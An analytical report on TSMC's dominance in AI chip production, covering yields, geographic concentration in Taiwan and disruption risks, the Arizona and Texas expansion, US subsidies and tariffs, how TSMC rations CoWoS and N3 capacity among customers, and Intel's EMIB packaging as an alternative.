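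For a 1 cm² phone chip, the yields would be 90 and 82 percent, and a modest discount would make up the difference. A foundry that is slightly behind can still compete for phone chips, even if it is unattractive for large AI dies. Spare circuits reduce the gap for AI chips but don't eliminate it. TSMC also practices on phone chips, which made up most of the demand for N3 before AI chips moved to the node.

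### Why few rivals can afford to catch up

Each node requires new research, machines and buildings, and only a company with high sales can pay for them. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018 because of the cost.

The gap in resources has since become very large. The ten biggest foundries had combined revenue of $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC accounted for $40.2 billion of this. The other nine took in about $13.3 billion, or $53 billion a year at that rate, which is less than TSMC's 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion.

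Samsung's 5.9 percent share works out to roughly $13 billion a year in foundry revenue, about a fifth of what TSMC is investing. Samsung can spend more than that revenue suggests because it can support its foundry with profits from memory, as an analyst pointed out on TSMC's July call. But it has to choose between spending on foundry lines and on memory lines, and memory has recently been extremely profitable.

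Design software and ready-made circuits also make it harder for customers to leave TSMC. Three companies sell 74 percent of chip-design software, by Akimitsu's figures, and they adapt their tools to each foundry's process. Other firms sell ready-made circuits, such as memory interfaces, already tested on TSMC's nodes. TSMC encourages customers to reuse this work. For example, its planned A13 process follows design rules compatible with A14, so a customer can move a design from A14 to A13 without starting again.

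These advantages reinforce each other. Customers bring volume, which improves yields and pays for the next node, and a better node attracts more customers. TSMC served 534 customers in 2025, so when one customer's product fails, it can often fill the production line with other orders. A rival with a good process but few customers starts without these benefits.

### Why the factories are close together

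TSMC keeps most of its fabs in Taiwan partly because it develops its processes there. When a new node has problems, its developers can reach the production line quickly, and experienced technicians can move between fabs. Nearby fabs can also share work when one runs short of a particular machine.

Packaging plants and suppliers also benefit from being near the fabs. Substrate makers such as Kinsus and Unimicron are in Taiwan, as are many of the contractors that test chips and assemble servers. A supplier of chemicals or spare parts can serve several fabs from one warehouse.

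TSMC's plans in the United States also reflect the advantages of building new fabs beside existing ones. In an application for a tax break in Texas, the company listed the workforce, logistics and supplier network around its Phoenix site as reasons to expand in Arizona instead, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電德州設廠細節曝！*.

Cost is another reason the capacity is concentrated in Taiwan. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) quotes Wendell Huang as saying that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan.

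### What an earthquake, a blockade or a war would stop

If exports from Taiwan stopped, data centers would keep running the accelerators they already had. The supply of new ones would end within about two months, because CoWoS packaging happens roughly eight weeks before shipment. The supply could end sooner, since some testing and server assembly also take place in Taiwan.

How long the shortage lasted would depend on what happened to the fabs. The estimates below use production times from earlier sections and cover only AI chips. The wider economic losses would be far larger, because Taiwan also makes chips for phones, cars and PCs. Akimitsu cites a 2016 study by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that natural disasters that hit suppliers also caused large losses for their customers, especially when the input was specialized and hard to replace.

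Earthquakes are the most familiar danger. After a strong one in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours, although it had to scrap some wafers. A worse earthquake could ruin every wafer in production. Since a wafer spends about three months in the fab, TSMC would lose about three months of output, plus whatever it couldn't make during repairs. Its N3 fabs are concentrated in Tainan, where it is adding two more, so a single earthquake could affect much of the N3 supply.

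A blockade might leave the fabs undamaged but without power. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and has usually stored less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, a major source of its electricity. If a blockade lasted eight weeks and a loss of power spoiled every wafer in the fabs, TSMC would lose eight weeks of production and about 13 weeks' worth of unfinished wafers, or about 21 weeks of output. If it could keep the fabs running, it would lose much less and could ship the accumulated chips afterward. Chips are light enough to fly out, so a blockade that stopped only ships would mainly threaten supplies of fuel and materials.

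A war could destroy TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Wei's estimate of two to three years to add a fab depends on TSMC having its engineers, its suppliers and a place in the queue for machines. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. That is probably a better guide to how long it would take to rebuild somewhere new.

EUV machines would also be scarce. Taiwan makes roughly 240,000 wafers a month at the 3 to 5 nm nodes, assuming it has 85 percent of Epoch's world total. At 20 exposures per wafer and 75 exposures an hour per machine, replacing that capacity would take about 85 machines, which is all that ASML plans to produce in 2027. That count excludes the machines needed for N2, and Samsung and Intel would be trying to buy the same machines.

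### Does dependence on Taiwan deter an attack?

Some people call the chip industry Taiwan's "silicon shield" because they think its concentration on the island makes a war less likely. They argue that an attack would cut off chips that China itself needs and give the United States a strong reason to intervene.

Thompson thinks that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, and that AI depended on TSMC, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles, without invading. He therefore wants China to depend on TSMC too. He would sell Nvidia chips to China and let Chinese companies such as Huawei order from TSMC, but ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs.

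Thompson quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who calls selling advanced chips to China a big mistake and compares it to giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replies that nuclear weapons, unlike advanced chips, don't depend on factories within easy range of the other side's missiles.

A gap in his argument is that American data centers would keep the accelerators they already had. Destroying TSMC would stop production of most new AI chips, which would slow the growth of American AI without removing its lead. The attack would come too late to counter AI that already existed, so it makes more sense if China expects the decisive advantage to come from chips that TSMC has not yet made.

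Amodei's position also has a drawback, because the fewer chips China gets from TSMC, the less it has to lose from a war. How much this matters depends on how much chips influence China's decision whether to go to war. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and its leaders may care much more about sovereignty, their chances of winning and the American response than about chips.

As TSMC produces more in Arizona, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stop, and some Taiwanese critics fear that it will be less willing to defend the island. But China will also find it harder to pressure the United States by threatening to blockade Taiwan. No one can measure which effect is stronger, and both will stay small while Arizona makes so few of the chips.

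### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC's plan for Arizona has grown from $65 billion to $265 billion, with increases of $100 billion each in March 2025 and July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) reports 12 planned fabs and packaging plants, which average about $22 billion each. The total is more than four years of TSMC's worldwide capital spending at the 2026 rate, so the company can't build them all soon.

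TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, at a ceremony President Trump attended (Corrado, Pardo and Spector, 2026, *President Trump speaks at TSMC groundbreaking ceremony in north Phoenix*). Trump put the investment at $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters the total was still $265 billion, according to GeekRadar.

The table combines the status that GeekRadar gives in December with a July report, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

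| Arizona plant | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | In production | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Machines arriving | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction, machines due September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Not announced | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken December 2026 | No date |
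| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | No date |

The third fab may open earlier than TSMC's official target. The second fab needs roughly nine to 12 months from the arrival of its machines to volume production. At the same pace, the third would reach volume production between June and September 2028. However, it will run a newer process, and customers will have to approve their chips on it.

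TSMC has shown that it can make advanced chips well in Arizona. The City of Phoenix says yields at the first fab match those in Taiwan, according to TrendForce, and Chen reports that the fab contributes to profits. AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2 nm process in Phoenix and to use A14 there later, though it has given no dates for either.

### Where Arizona's AI dies go next

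In July 2026, all of the Blackwell dies made in Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026). Later that month, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the first dies for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, were also going to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction in December.

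In normal times, shipping wafers by air costs very little per chip, because a wafer weighs about 130 grams and carries dies for 15 or more GPUs. The trip adds only a few days to a process that takes months.

If something cut Taiwan off, Arizona could keep making Blackwell dies, but CoWoS packaging would fall to almost nothing, and so would the output of finished GPUs. Until the United States has enough capacity to package these dies, the Arizona fab offers little protection against a shutdown in Taiwan. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to expand packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026)).

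Even domestic packaging would leave gaps. The memory stacks come mainly from South Korea, and many of the substrates come from Taiwan and Japan.

### Japan and Texas

TSMC's second fab in Japan is due to make N3 wafers from 2028. It will be the company's only fab outside Taiwan and the United States suited to current AI accelerators. The first Japanese fab is adding capacity for image sensors, and the German fab will serve carmakers and industrial customers. AI dies from the N3 fab will have to go elsewhere for CoWoS packaging unless TSMC or another company builds a suitable line in Japan.

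In October 2026, Wei said that TSMC was looking at sites outside Arizona, including Texas, according to 张's transcript. TSMC was also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. Wei said ownership was open but that TSMC would have to run any such fab itself.

TSMC advanced its Texas plan in November by applying for a tax break on a $22.6 billion fab near College Station, which would make chips at 2 nm or more advanced nodes. The site covers more than 3,200 acres and could hold more than one fab. 黃 reports that construction would begin in 2027 and commercial operation in 2031, which is too late to ease the current shortage.

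TSMC told Taiwanese media that its plan for a Texas fab was not final and that it had filed the documents to keep communication with local people transparent (謝, *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (2026)). The state comptroller supports the application for tax incentives, and the local school district will hold a public hearing on December 10 (KXXV, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026)). The governor and the district must both approve the application.

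The tax break would save TSMC an estimated $354 million over 20 years, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). That is less than 2 percent of the construction budget. It might lead TSMC to choose Texas over Arizona if the two were otherwise close, but it would do little to bring costs in either state down to Taiwan's level.

### What it costs to build outside Taiwan

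Huang's figure of four to five times the cost probably applies to the building rather than the whole fab, because ASML and other suppliers charge similar prices for machines everywhere. The Texas application allows about $14 billion for machines and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property. If the $8.6 billion portion would cost a quarter or a fifth as much in Taiwan, the same fab would cost around $16 billion there, and the Texas fab would be 40 to 44 percent more expensive.

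The effect on annual costs is smaller because buildings last longer than machines. If TSMC depreciates the machines over five years and the buildings over 20, the annual charge is about $3.2 billion in Texas and $2.9 billion in Taiwan, a difference of 11 or 12 percent. American labor and materials also cost more, and a small site can't spread its overhead over as many wafers.

In October, TSMC estimated that its overseas fabs would reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points later. With revenue of about $176 billion, the 2026 reduction would lower gross profit by roughly $3.5 billion.

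A small reduction in TSMC's overall margin can reflect a much lower margin at its overseas fabs. If those fabs brought in 5 percent of revenue, a two-point reduction would mean their margin was 40 points lower than the margin in Taiwan. If they brought in 10 percent, the gap would be 20 points. The gap should narrow as new fabs fill up, but TSMC will keep opening others.

A company with thinner margins than TSMC's might not be able to absorb this, which is another reason capacity stays concentrated in TSMC longer than in Taiwan.

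### American subsidies and tariffs

The US government has used money and pressure to bring fabs to America. In November 2024, the Commerce Department and TSMC finalized a CHIPS and Science Act award for TSMC's Arizona fabs (SIA, 2024). Congress also created a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories, and in 2025 raised it to 35 percent for projects that start construction by the end of 2026.

The tax credit is much more valuable than the Texas tax break and could be worth up to $7.9 billion for an Arizona fab with the same $22.6 billion budget. That could cover all of the extra cost of building in the United States, which was $6.4 billion to $6.9 billion in the estimate above. Higher operating costs would remain, and Taiwan has tax incentives of its own. The deadline also gave TSMC a reason to break ground in Arizona before the end of the year. A Texas fab started in 2027 would not qualify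 under those terms.

In discussing the CHIPS Act projects, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites a projected increase in the American share of leading-edge logic manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. By July 2025, companies had reported completing 24 of the projects' 161 milestones, and they expected to finish about two-thirds of the projects by the end of 2028. Reaching 20 percent by 2030 depends on companies keeping to these schedules.

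Tariffs instead make imported chips more expensive. The United States and Taiwan reached a trade and investment deal in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it provides for $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies and another $250 billion to bring other parts of the supply chain to the United States. As the governments first announced it, the deal also let Taiwanese chipmakers import chips free of certain tariffs in proportion to the capacity they were building in the United States.

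Such a rule rewards TSMC for building some fabs in the United States while it keeps most of its production in Taiwan. A plain tariff would probably have moved little AI chip production in the short run. TSMC's customers have almost no other supplier, and they value accelerators so highly that many would pay the tariff.

Thompson doubts that companies will spend much to insure against a war that may never happen. He expects them to support production elsewhere only when the chip shortage costs them enough. The Arizona plan partly fits this view. Wei justified the extra $100 billion by citing strong demand from American customers, but TSMC also announced it after a trade deal and while a large tax credit was available.

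### Taiwanese rules and the newest processes

TSMC also needs the Taiwanese government's approval to invest abroad. In 2025, Taiwanese officials said that the company had not yet applied for approval of the additional $100 billion US investment it had announced that March, and that the economics ministry would have to review it (Zafar, in *TSMC Yet To Submit Details Of $100 Billion US Chip Investment*). The government has generally wanted the newest processes to run in Taiwan first.

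TSMC's schedule is consistent with that. N2 entered volume production in Taiwan in late 2025 and will reach Arizona around 2028 at the earliest. N3 will arrive there more than four years after its start in Taiwan. TSMC might well have chosen similar delays even without a rule, because copying a process that already works is easier than starting one far from the engineers who developed it.

Because of the delay, production on TSMC's newest process stays in Taiwan, whichever process that is at the time. TSMC plans to have started A14 production by the time Arizona makes N2 wafers in volume, and some AI chip designers will want A14 instead. The risk from concentration in Taiwan therefore falls more slowly for the newest chips than for leading-edge chips in general.

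Arizona will have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond once the company completes all of its announced projects, according to City of Phoenix figures reported by TrendForce. If TSMC still had 90 percent of the world's capacity at those nodes, and the rest of its fabs for them were in Taiwan, Taiwan would have 63 percent of the world's capacity.

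## Who gets the scarce capacity?

TSMC has chosen not to raise prices until demand falls to match supply, so it has to decide how much capacity each customer gets. The shortage will probably last, since TSMC said in October 2026 that it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). The company keeps its contracts secret, so outsiders rely on executives' remarks and analysts' estimates.

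### How TSMC divides its output

In July, Wei said he didn't want to squeeze customers out of the market and wanted them to be able to trust TSMC. He said a customer choosing a foundry has to learn its process, make test chips and prepare for production, which takes about five years (TSMC's transcript). A designer who has done all that can't leave when the price goes up. But TSMC has a commercial reason not to take advantage of this, because designers would then be more reluctant to depend on it for their next chip.

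Customers tell TSMC years ahead what they plan to make, and they negotiate CoWoS capacity more than a year in advance, according to Wallstreetcn's *谁在抢CoWoS？*. Dividing output in proportion to orders, the simplest way to ration it, would reward customers for exaggerating. Suppose TSMC has 100 wafers and two customers need 80 each. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one raises its order to 160, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. Both customers have a reason to inflate their orders, and TSMC can no longer tell how much they need.

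This is why TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts and inspects data centers. 박 reports that TSMC also checks the cloud companies' capital spending and finances. A cloud company may sincerely want the chips but be unable to pay for them.

Customers can also back their forecasts with money. Nvidia's annual report mentions premiums and deposits to secure supply. A deposit makes building capacity less risky for the foundry. The invented fab in the section on wafer capacity needed a 56 percent chance of selling a wafer to justify building. If the customer forfeits $5,000 when it doesn't take the wafer, the foundry needs only a 41 percent chance. If the forfeit is $11,100, which covers the depreciation, the foundry can't lose money on the capacity.

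Deposits do less to discourage inflated forecasts. If a cloud company would make $60,000 from the chips on a wafer, it should be willing to risk a $5,000 deposit whenever its chance of needing them is above 8 percent. So even with deposits, TSMC has to check demand itself.

Some chip designers now invest in the companies that buy their chips. When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC would do the same, Wei said it had no such arrangements so far.

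TSMC also prioritizes by type of product. Chiam and colleagues call the company a "kingmaker" and write that AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics for N3 wafers in 2026. AI chips bring in more money each because they have larger dies and more complex packages. They also account for most of TSMC's growth, while the phone and PC markets offer much less. The major AI developers have committed to buying computing power for several years, which makes demand easier to predict.

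TSMC can't give all its wafers to accelerators because servers also need central processors. Wei said TSMC works with customers to keep the supply of central processors, GPUs and custom accelerators in balance. TSMC seems to prioritize accelerators more strictly in packaging. According to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), TSMC gives CoWoS capacity to accelerators first, and orders for server processors are going to packaging contractors.

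### Customers' shares of CoWoS

The table shows Morgan Stanley's estimates of how many CoWoS wafers each major customer wants, in thousands, using the breakdown in Wallstreetcn's article. *台积电订单排名出炉* (快科技, 2026) reported nearly the same totals on June 27, so the estimates date from around mid-2026.

| Customer | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 56% | 1,222 | 46% |
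| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 9% | 530 | 20% |
| Amazon (through Annapurna and Alchip) | 88 | 6% | 126 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Marvell | 17 | 1% | 64 | 2% |
| GUC | 14 | 1% | 60 | 2% |
| Xilinx (owned by AMD) and Cisco | 15 | 1% | 16 | 1% |
| Total | 1,384 | | 2,682 | |

The article rounds Nvidia's 2027 demand to 1.2 million wafers. The table uses 1,222,000, which matches both the total and the increase that the article gives.

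Google doesn't appear because it orders through other companies. Broadcom's wafers are for Google's TPUs and for network switch chips, and MediaTek's growth comes mainly from another TPU. Even if both companies used all their wafers for TPUs, Google would account for about a quarter of demand in each year.

AMD's figure includes server processors that contractors package outside TSMC. These take about 50,000 wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027. Without them, AMD's share rises only from 6 to 11 percent and Nvidia's falls from 58 to 51 percent, so AMD is gaining on Nvidia at TSMC much more slowly than in the table.

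These figures are estimates of demand, and some customers will get less than they want. The bank UBS expects the whole industry's capacity for this kind of packaging to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 at the end of 2027. If capacity grows steadily, the industry can process about 2.46 million wafers in 2027, which is 8 percent less than Morgan Stanley's estimate of total demand.

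An overall shortage of 8 percent can be much larger for small customers. If Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom got everything they wanted, only 224,000 wafers would remain for the other companies in the table, about half of the 446,000 they want. TSMC may not divide capacity this way, but the example shows why small customers care so much about its priorities.

### Customers' shares of N3

Wallstreetcn's article also reports UBS's estimate that Apple will use 38 percent of N3 capacity in 2026, and Nvidia and Broadcom 10 percent each. UBS expects Nvidia's share to rise to 30 percent in 2027 and Broadcom's to 16 percent, while Apple's falls to 14 percent.

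Nvidia's 2026 share of N3 wafers is low because Blackwell, which still makes up most of its shipments, uses the older 5 nm-class process. If total N3 output grew by a quarter in 2027, Nvidia would get almost four times as many N3 wafers as in 2026, and Apple less than half as many. Phone makers had already planned to move many of their chips to N2, so Apple's decline doesn't mean that Nvidia is pushing it out.

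UBS estimates that cloud AI products use 35 percent of N3 in 2026, far below Chiam and colleagues' estimate of just under 60 percent. The two sources may define AI chips differently, but a gap this wide means the individual shares are also rough. Both expect AI's share to rise sharply in 2027.

### What changed in the third quarter of 2026

TSMC adjusted its allocations in the third quarter as customers changed their orders. In September, Chen, citing supply-chain sources, reported that Nvidia and Apple still had the most advanced wafer and packaging capacity, but that Amazon had sent TSMC more AI chip designs for production and Annapurna had received more 3 nm capacity. A finished design is better evidence of demand than a forecast, because the customer has already paid for the engineering and soon has to pay for masks.

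The extra wafers don't seem to have been enough. In August, Morgan Stanley expected Amazon to get 2.38 million Trainium3 chips in 2027, up 40 percent from 1.7 million in 2026. By early December, the bank had cut its forecast to 2 million, an increase of only 18 percent (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*). The bank blamed shortages of components and data center infrastructure, and competition for TSMC's 3 nm process. Amazon's chip chief, Peter DeSantis, has also named TSMC's capacity as a key constraint.

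Amazon nevertheless seems committed to TSMC. DIGITIMES reported on December 4 that a senior chip executive at Amazon's cloud business was still relying on TSMC and other Taiwanese suppliers and urging them to expand more aggressively.

In August, Yang (2026) reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley also expected AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. The bank attributed this to AI agents, which carry out tasks by running other software and so need more central processors. In the mid-year estimates, Nvidia's demand still grows by 442,000 wafers in 2027, slightly more than AMD's does.

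### What happens to everyone else

The main options for phone and PC companies that can't get enough N3 wafers are to sell their existing products for longer or to move their next chips straight to N2, according to Chiam and colleagues. The companies affected include Qualcomm and MediaTek, which make phone chips on N3, and Intel, which has used N3 for some of its PC processors. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up moves to N2 that these companies had already planned.

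It is hard to tell how many phone chips AI has displaced, because demand for phones was weakening anyway. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had ordered chips expecting phone sales to grow by a few percent in 2026. By March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that sales would instead fall by more than 10 percent, because expensive memory was raising phone prices. TSMC's smartphone revenue still grew by 10 percent between the second and third quarters, compared with 22 percent for high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips (张's transcript). Phone makers are still getting a lot of chips, though some of the growth probably reflects the usual autumn phone launches and more expensive N2 wafers.

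Smaller AI chip companies have fewer options. Many reach TSMC through design-service firms such as GUC, whose total demand for CoWoS in 2026 is less than 2 percent of Nvidia's. A startup with only one product has nothing else to sell while it waits for capacity. The evidence is thin because startups rarely publish their wafer orders or wait times.

Chen (2026), in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*, reported in July that foundries using older processes were raising prices, as were packaging companies, and that some chip designers had orders but no supply. AI data centers need large numbers of power-management chips, which foundries make on older processes such as 90 nanometers and 0.18 micrometers. A company that makes power chips for other products may have to compete for the same production lines.

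Wei described a narrower shortage the same month, affecting power-management chips and some sensors. He said most other chips on older processes were not in short supply, because consumer demand was weak.

### How much prices have risen

In October, TSMC was rumored to be considering a CoWoS price increase of up to 20 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, the rumor comes from TrendForce, which cited supply-chain sources and local media, and TSMC had not confirmed it by October 27. Taiwanese coverage of the same rumor is therefore not independent confirmation.

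A rough calculation suggests that a 20 percent increase in packaging prices would hardly reduce demand. In 2025, TSMC earned about $13 billion from advanced packaging, slightly over 10 percent of its revenue, and processed roughly 645,000 CoWoS wafers. Even if all the packaging revenue came from CoWoS, the average price would be about $20,000 per wafer. At ten packages per wafer, the increase would add $400 to the price of each package. Nvidia sells its data center GPUs for tens of thousands of dollars, so it would still want as many packages as it could get, and TSMC would still have to ration them.

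TSMC has room to raise wafer prices too. Its gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter, and Wei said he was jealous of a memory maker's 86 percent. In October, he said prices would depend on the technology and on where TSMC makes the wafers, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, so customers who want wafers from Arizona will probably pay more. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

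### Does rationing favor established companies?

TSMC's way of allocating capacity favors companies that are already large, because they can pay deposits, show a long record of purchases and point to data centers under construction. The capacity they receive lets them sell more chips, which helps them justify a larger request the following year.

TSMC also decides between competitors. Nvidia, AMD and Google offer accelerators to many of the same AI developers, and moving 10,000 CoWoS wafers from one of these three companies to another would move about 100,000 Rubin-sized packages. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so it has less reason to favor some customers over others than Samsung or Intel would. It also has a reason to help Nvidia's rivals, since a customer that bought most of its output could demand lower prices. But customers have no public rules to appeal to if they think TSMC has treated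 them unfairly.

On the July call, an analyst said that TSMC's five largest customers seemed more important to it than ever. Wei wasn't worried, and said many new companies were entering the AI industry and some customers were growing very fast. The Morgan Stanley estimates partly support him, because they show demand from MediaTek, GUC, AMD and Marvell roughly quadrupling in 2027. But these are established chip companies, so their growth is weak evidence about a startup's chances of getting capacity.

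The case for TSMC's approach is that the alternatives could be worse. If it divided capacity in proportion to orders, customers would panic and order far more than they needed. TSMC might then build too many fabs, or distrust the orders and build too few. If it sold capacity to the highest bidder, Nvidia and the cloud companies could outbid almost anyone, and phone makers and startups would probably get less than they do now. Designers also couldn't plan a chip several years ahead without knowing what its wafers would cost.

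TSMC's checks for inflated orders put new companies at a disadvantage because these companies lack the evidence TSMC uses, such as past purchases and nearly finished data centers. Amazon's extra N3 allocation suggests that a customer can get more capacity by bringing finished designs, but Amazon already had large data centers and plenty of money. A startup with an equally good chip would find it much harder to prove that it needed the wafers.

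## Can other packaging suppliers take up the work?

A chip designer that can't get enough CoWoS capacity can keep buying dies from TSMC and have another company package them. This is a smaller change than moving to another foundry, because the transistors stay the same. Intel has the most advanced alternative for large AI chips, called EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge). Samsung and several packaging contractors also have their own methods.

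### Where the bridge sits

EMIB and CoWoS-L both connect neighboring dies through small silicon bridges. CoWoS-L places the bridges in an interposer on top of the substrate, while EMIB has no interposer and embeds them in the substrate.

To make an EMIB substrate, a manufacturer glues each bridge into a cavity in the organic material and adds layers of insulation and copper on top. A machine then solders the compute dies and memory stacks directly to the substrate. According to Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025), this last stage is standard package assembly, and only the substrate is unusual. A die needs closely spaced bumps only where it overlaps a bridge.

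EMIB avoids the wafer-level steps that occupy TSMC's CoWoS lines, but it shifts much of the precision work to making substrates, which are already scarce.

Intel has made EMIB packages in volume since 2017, with dies from its own factories and from other foundries. A designer can use EMIB without buying wafers from Intel.

### How power reaches the dies

The original EMIB was a poor fit for accelerators with the newest memory. Dies draw their power from below, but the first bridges had no vertical connections, so current for the area above a bridge had to flow around it, through the substrate and the die's wiring. The longer path has more resistance, so the voltage drops more. The circuits that communicate with HBM sit right above the bridges, and HBM4 makes them harder to power because it has twice as many connections as HBM3 and needs extra supply voltages.

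EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridge, so power can go straight up through it. Intel claims that this reduces the voltage drop by 68 to 80 percent (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). The bridge also contains capacitors to steady the power supply.

Intel has simulated EMIB-T with HBM4E, the next version of the memory. At 12 gigabits per second per connection, the receiver could reliably read each bit during about 67 percent of its time slot. With a small change to the contacts, the figure stayed above 60 percent at 16 gigabits per second. The results suggest that signal quality won't prevent EMIB-T from supporting HBM4E, though a real package will vary more than a simulated one.

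TSMC's CoWoS-L already supplies power vertically. Ahmad and colleagues consider TSMC ahead in several features, including deep-trench capacitors and bridges that contain voltage regulators or other active circuits. Intel's EMIB-T is mostly catching up in electrical performance, so it appeals mainly for its available capacity, cost and size.

### What does "nine reticles" mean?

On December 4, 2026, Intel said it had begun making a nine-reticle package measuring 120 by 120 mm. Seok-Hee Lee, who runs its packaging production, said no other company had started production at that size (권, 2026, *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*). TSMC's largest CoWoS package in volume production measures 5.5 reticles, so Intel might seem far ahead.

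However, TSMC counts the area of the interposer, while Intel counts the combined area of the compute and memory silicon, as GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains. Dies never cover an interposer completely, so Intel's method gives a lower number for the same package.

TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028 that holds about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If each compute die measures 800 mm² and each stack covers about 120 mm², the silicon adds up to 10,400 mm², or about 12 reticles. Intel plans to exceed 12 reticles in 2028, so both companies are aiming for packages of about the same size that year.

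Analysts sometimes use a third measure, the area of the whole package. By that measure, Intel's existing Granite Rapids server processor is almost nine reticles, and the new 120 mm package is 17.

| | EMIB-T | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bridges | Inside the substrate | In an interposer above the substrate |
| Format for embedding them | Rectangular panels | Round 300 mm wafers |
| Largest size in late 2026 | 9 reticles of silicon, first batches | 5.5 reticles of interposer, in volume |
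| Plan for 2028 | More than 12 reticles of silicon | 14 reticles of interposer |
| Reported yield | About 90 percent (analyst) | Above 98 percent (TSMC) |

Intel's package is larger for now, with nine reticles of silicon that can't fit on TSMC's 5.5-reticle interposer. But TSMC has been making its package in volume for months, and Intel has only started.

### Panels, flatness and cost

Mark Gardner writes in *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry* that bridges use about 90 percent of the wafer they come from, while very large interposers use as little as 60 percent. Gardner is an Intel vice president, but the interposer counts given earlier support his claim about interposers. They work out to 67 percent of the wafer at 5.5 reticles and 55 percent at nine.

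An EMIB package also needs very little silicon for its connections. One Intel test package has a bridge of 3 by 18 mm. A wafer would supply about 1,180 bridges of that size, enough for 59 packages with 20 bridges each if none were defective. CoWoS-L shares most of this advantage because it also uses small bridges. EMIB's main advantage over CoWoS-L is that the large structure holding the bridges doesn't have to fit on a round wafer. TSMC's own panel method, CoPoS, may not be in commercial use until about 2030.

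Panels, like wafers, hold fewer packages as packages grow. Intel calls a 240 mm square a quarter panel, which implies that a full panel's usable area is about 480 mm on each side. Such a panel holds 36 substrates that are 80 mm square, but only 16 that are 120 mm square.

The substrate also has to be very flat. EMIB places even its finest bumps on organic material, whereas in CoWoS those bumps join the dies to the interposer and only coarser ones touch the organic substrate. At the expansion rates given earlier, a substrate free to move would shrink about 40 micrometers more than a die over the 16.5 mm from the die's middle to its far edge, and the newest EMIB-T bumps are only about 36 micrometers apart. Engineers can allow for some of this movement when they lay out the bumps, but bending is harder to correct.

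Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in a 240 mm sample that Intel exhibited in 2026. Intel had validated the 36-micrometer spacing only on packages with two reticles of silicon and hoped to certify it at 4.5 reticles by the end of the year, so the nine-reticle package probably uses wider spacing. Lori Scott, a marketing director at Intel, writes that glass substrates would stay flatter, but Intel still presents them as research.

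Intel's cost advantage depends on its yield. Bernstein analysts estimate that EMIB packaging costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip and that CoWoS costs $900 to $1,000 for a Rubin-class accelerator, according to *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* in Tom's Hardware. If EMIB-T cost $250 and yielded 90 percent, while CoWoS cost $950 and yielded 98 percent, the cost of EMIB-T's extra failures would outweigh its packaging savings once the dies and memory in each package cost more than about $7,600. If EMIB-T yielded 95 percent, it would be cheaper for packages with up to about $22,000 of dies and memory.

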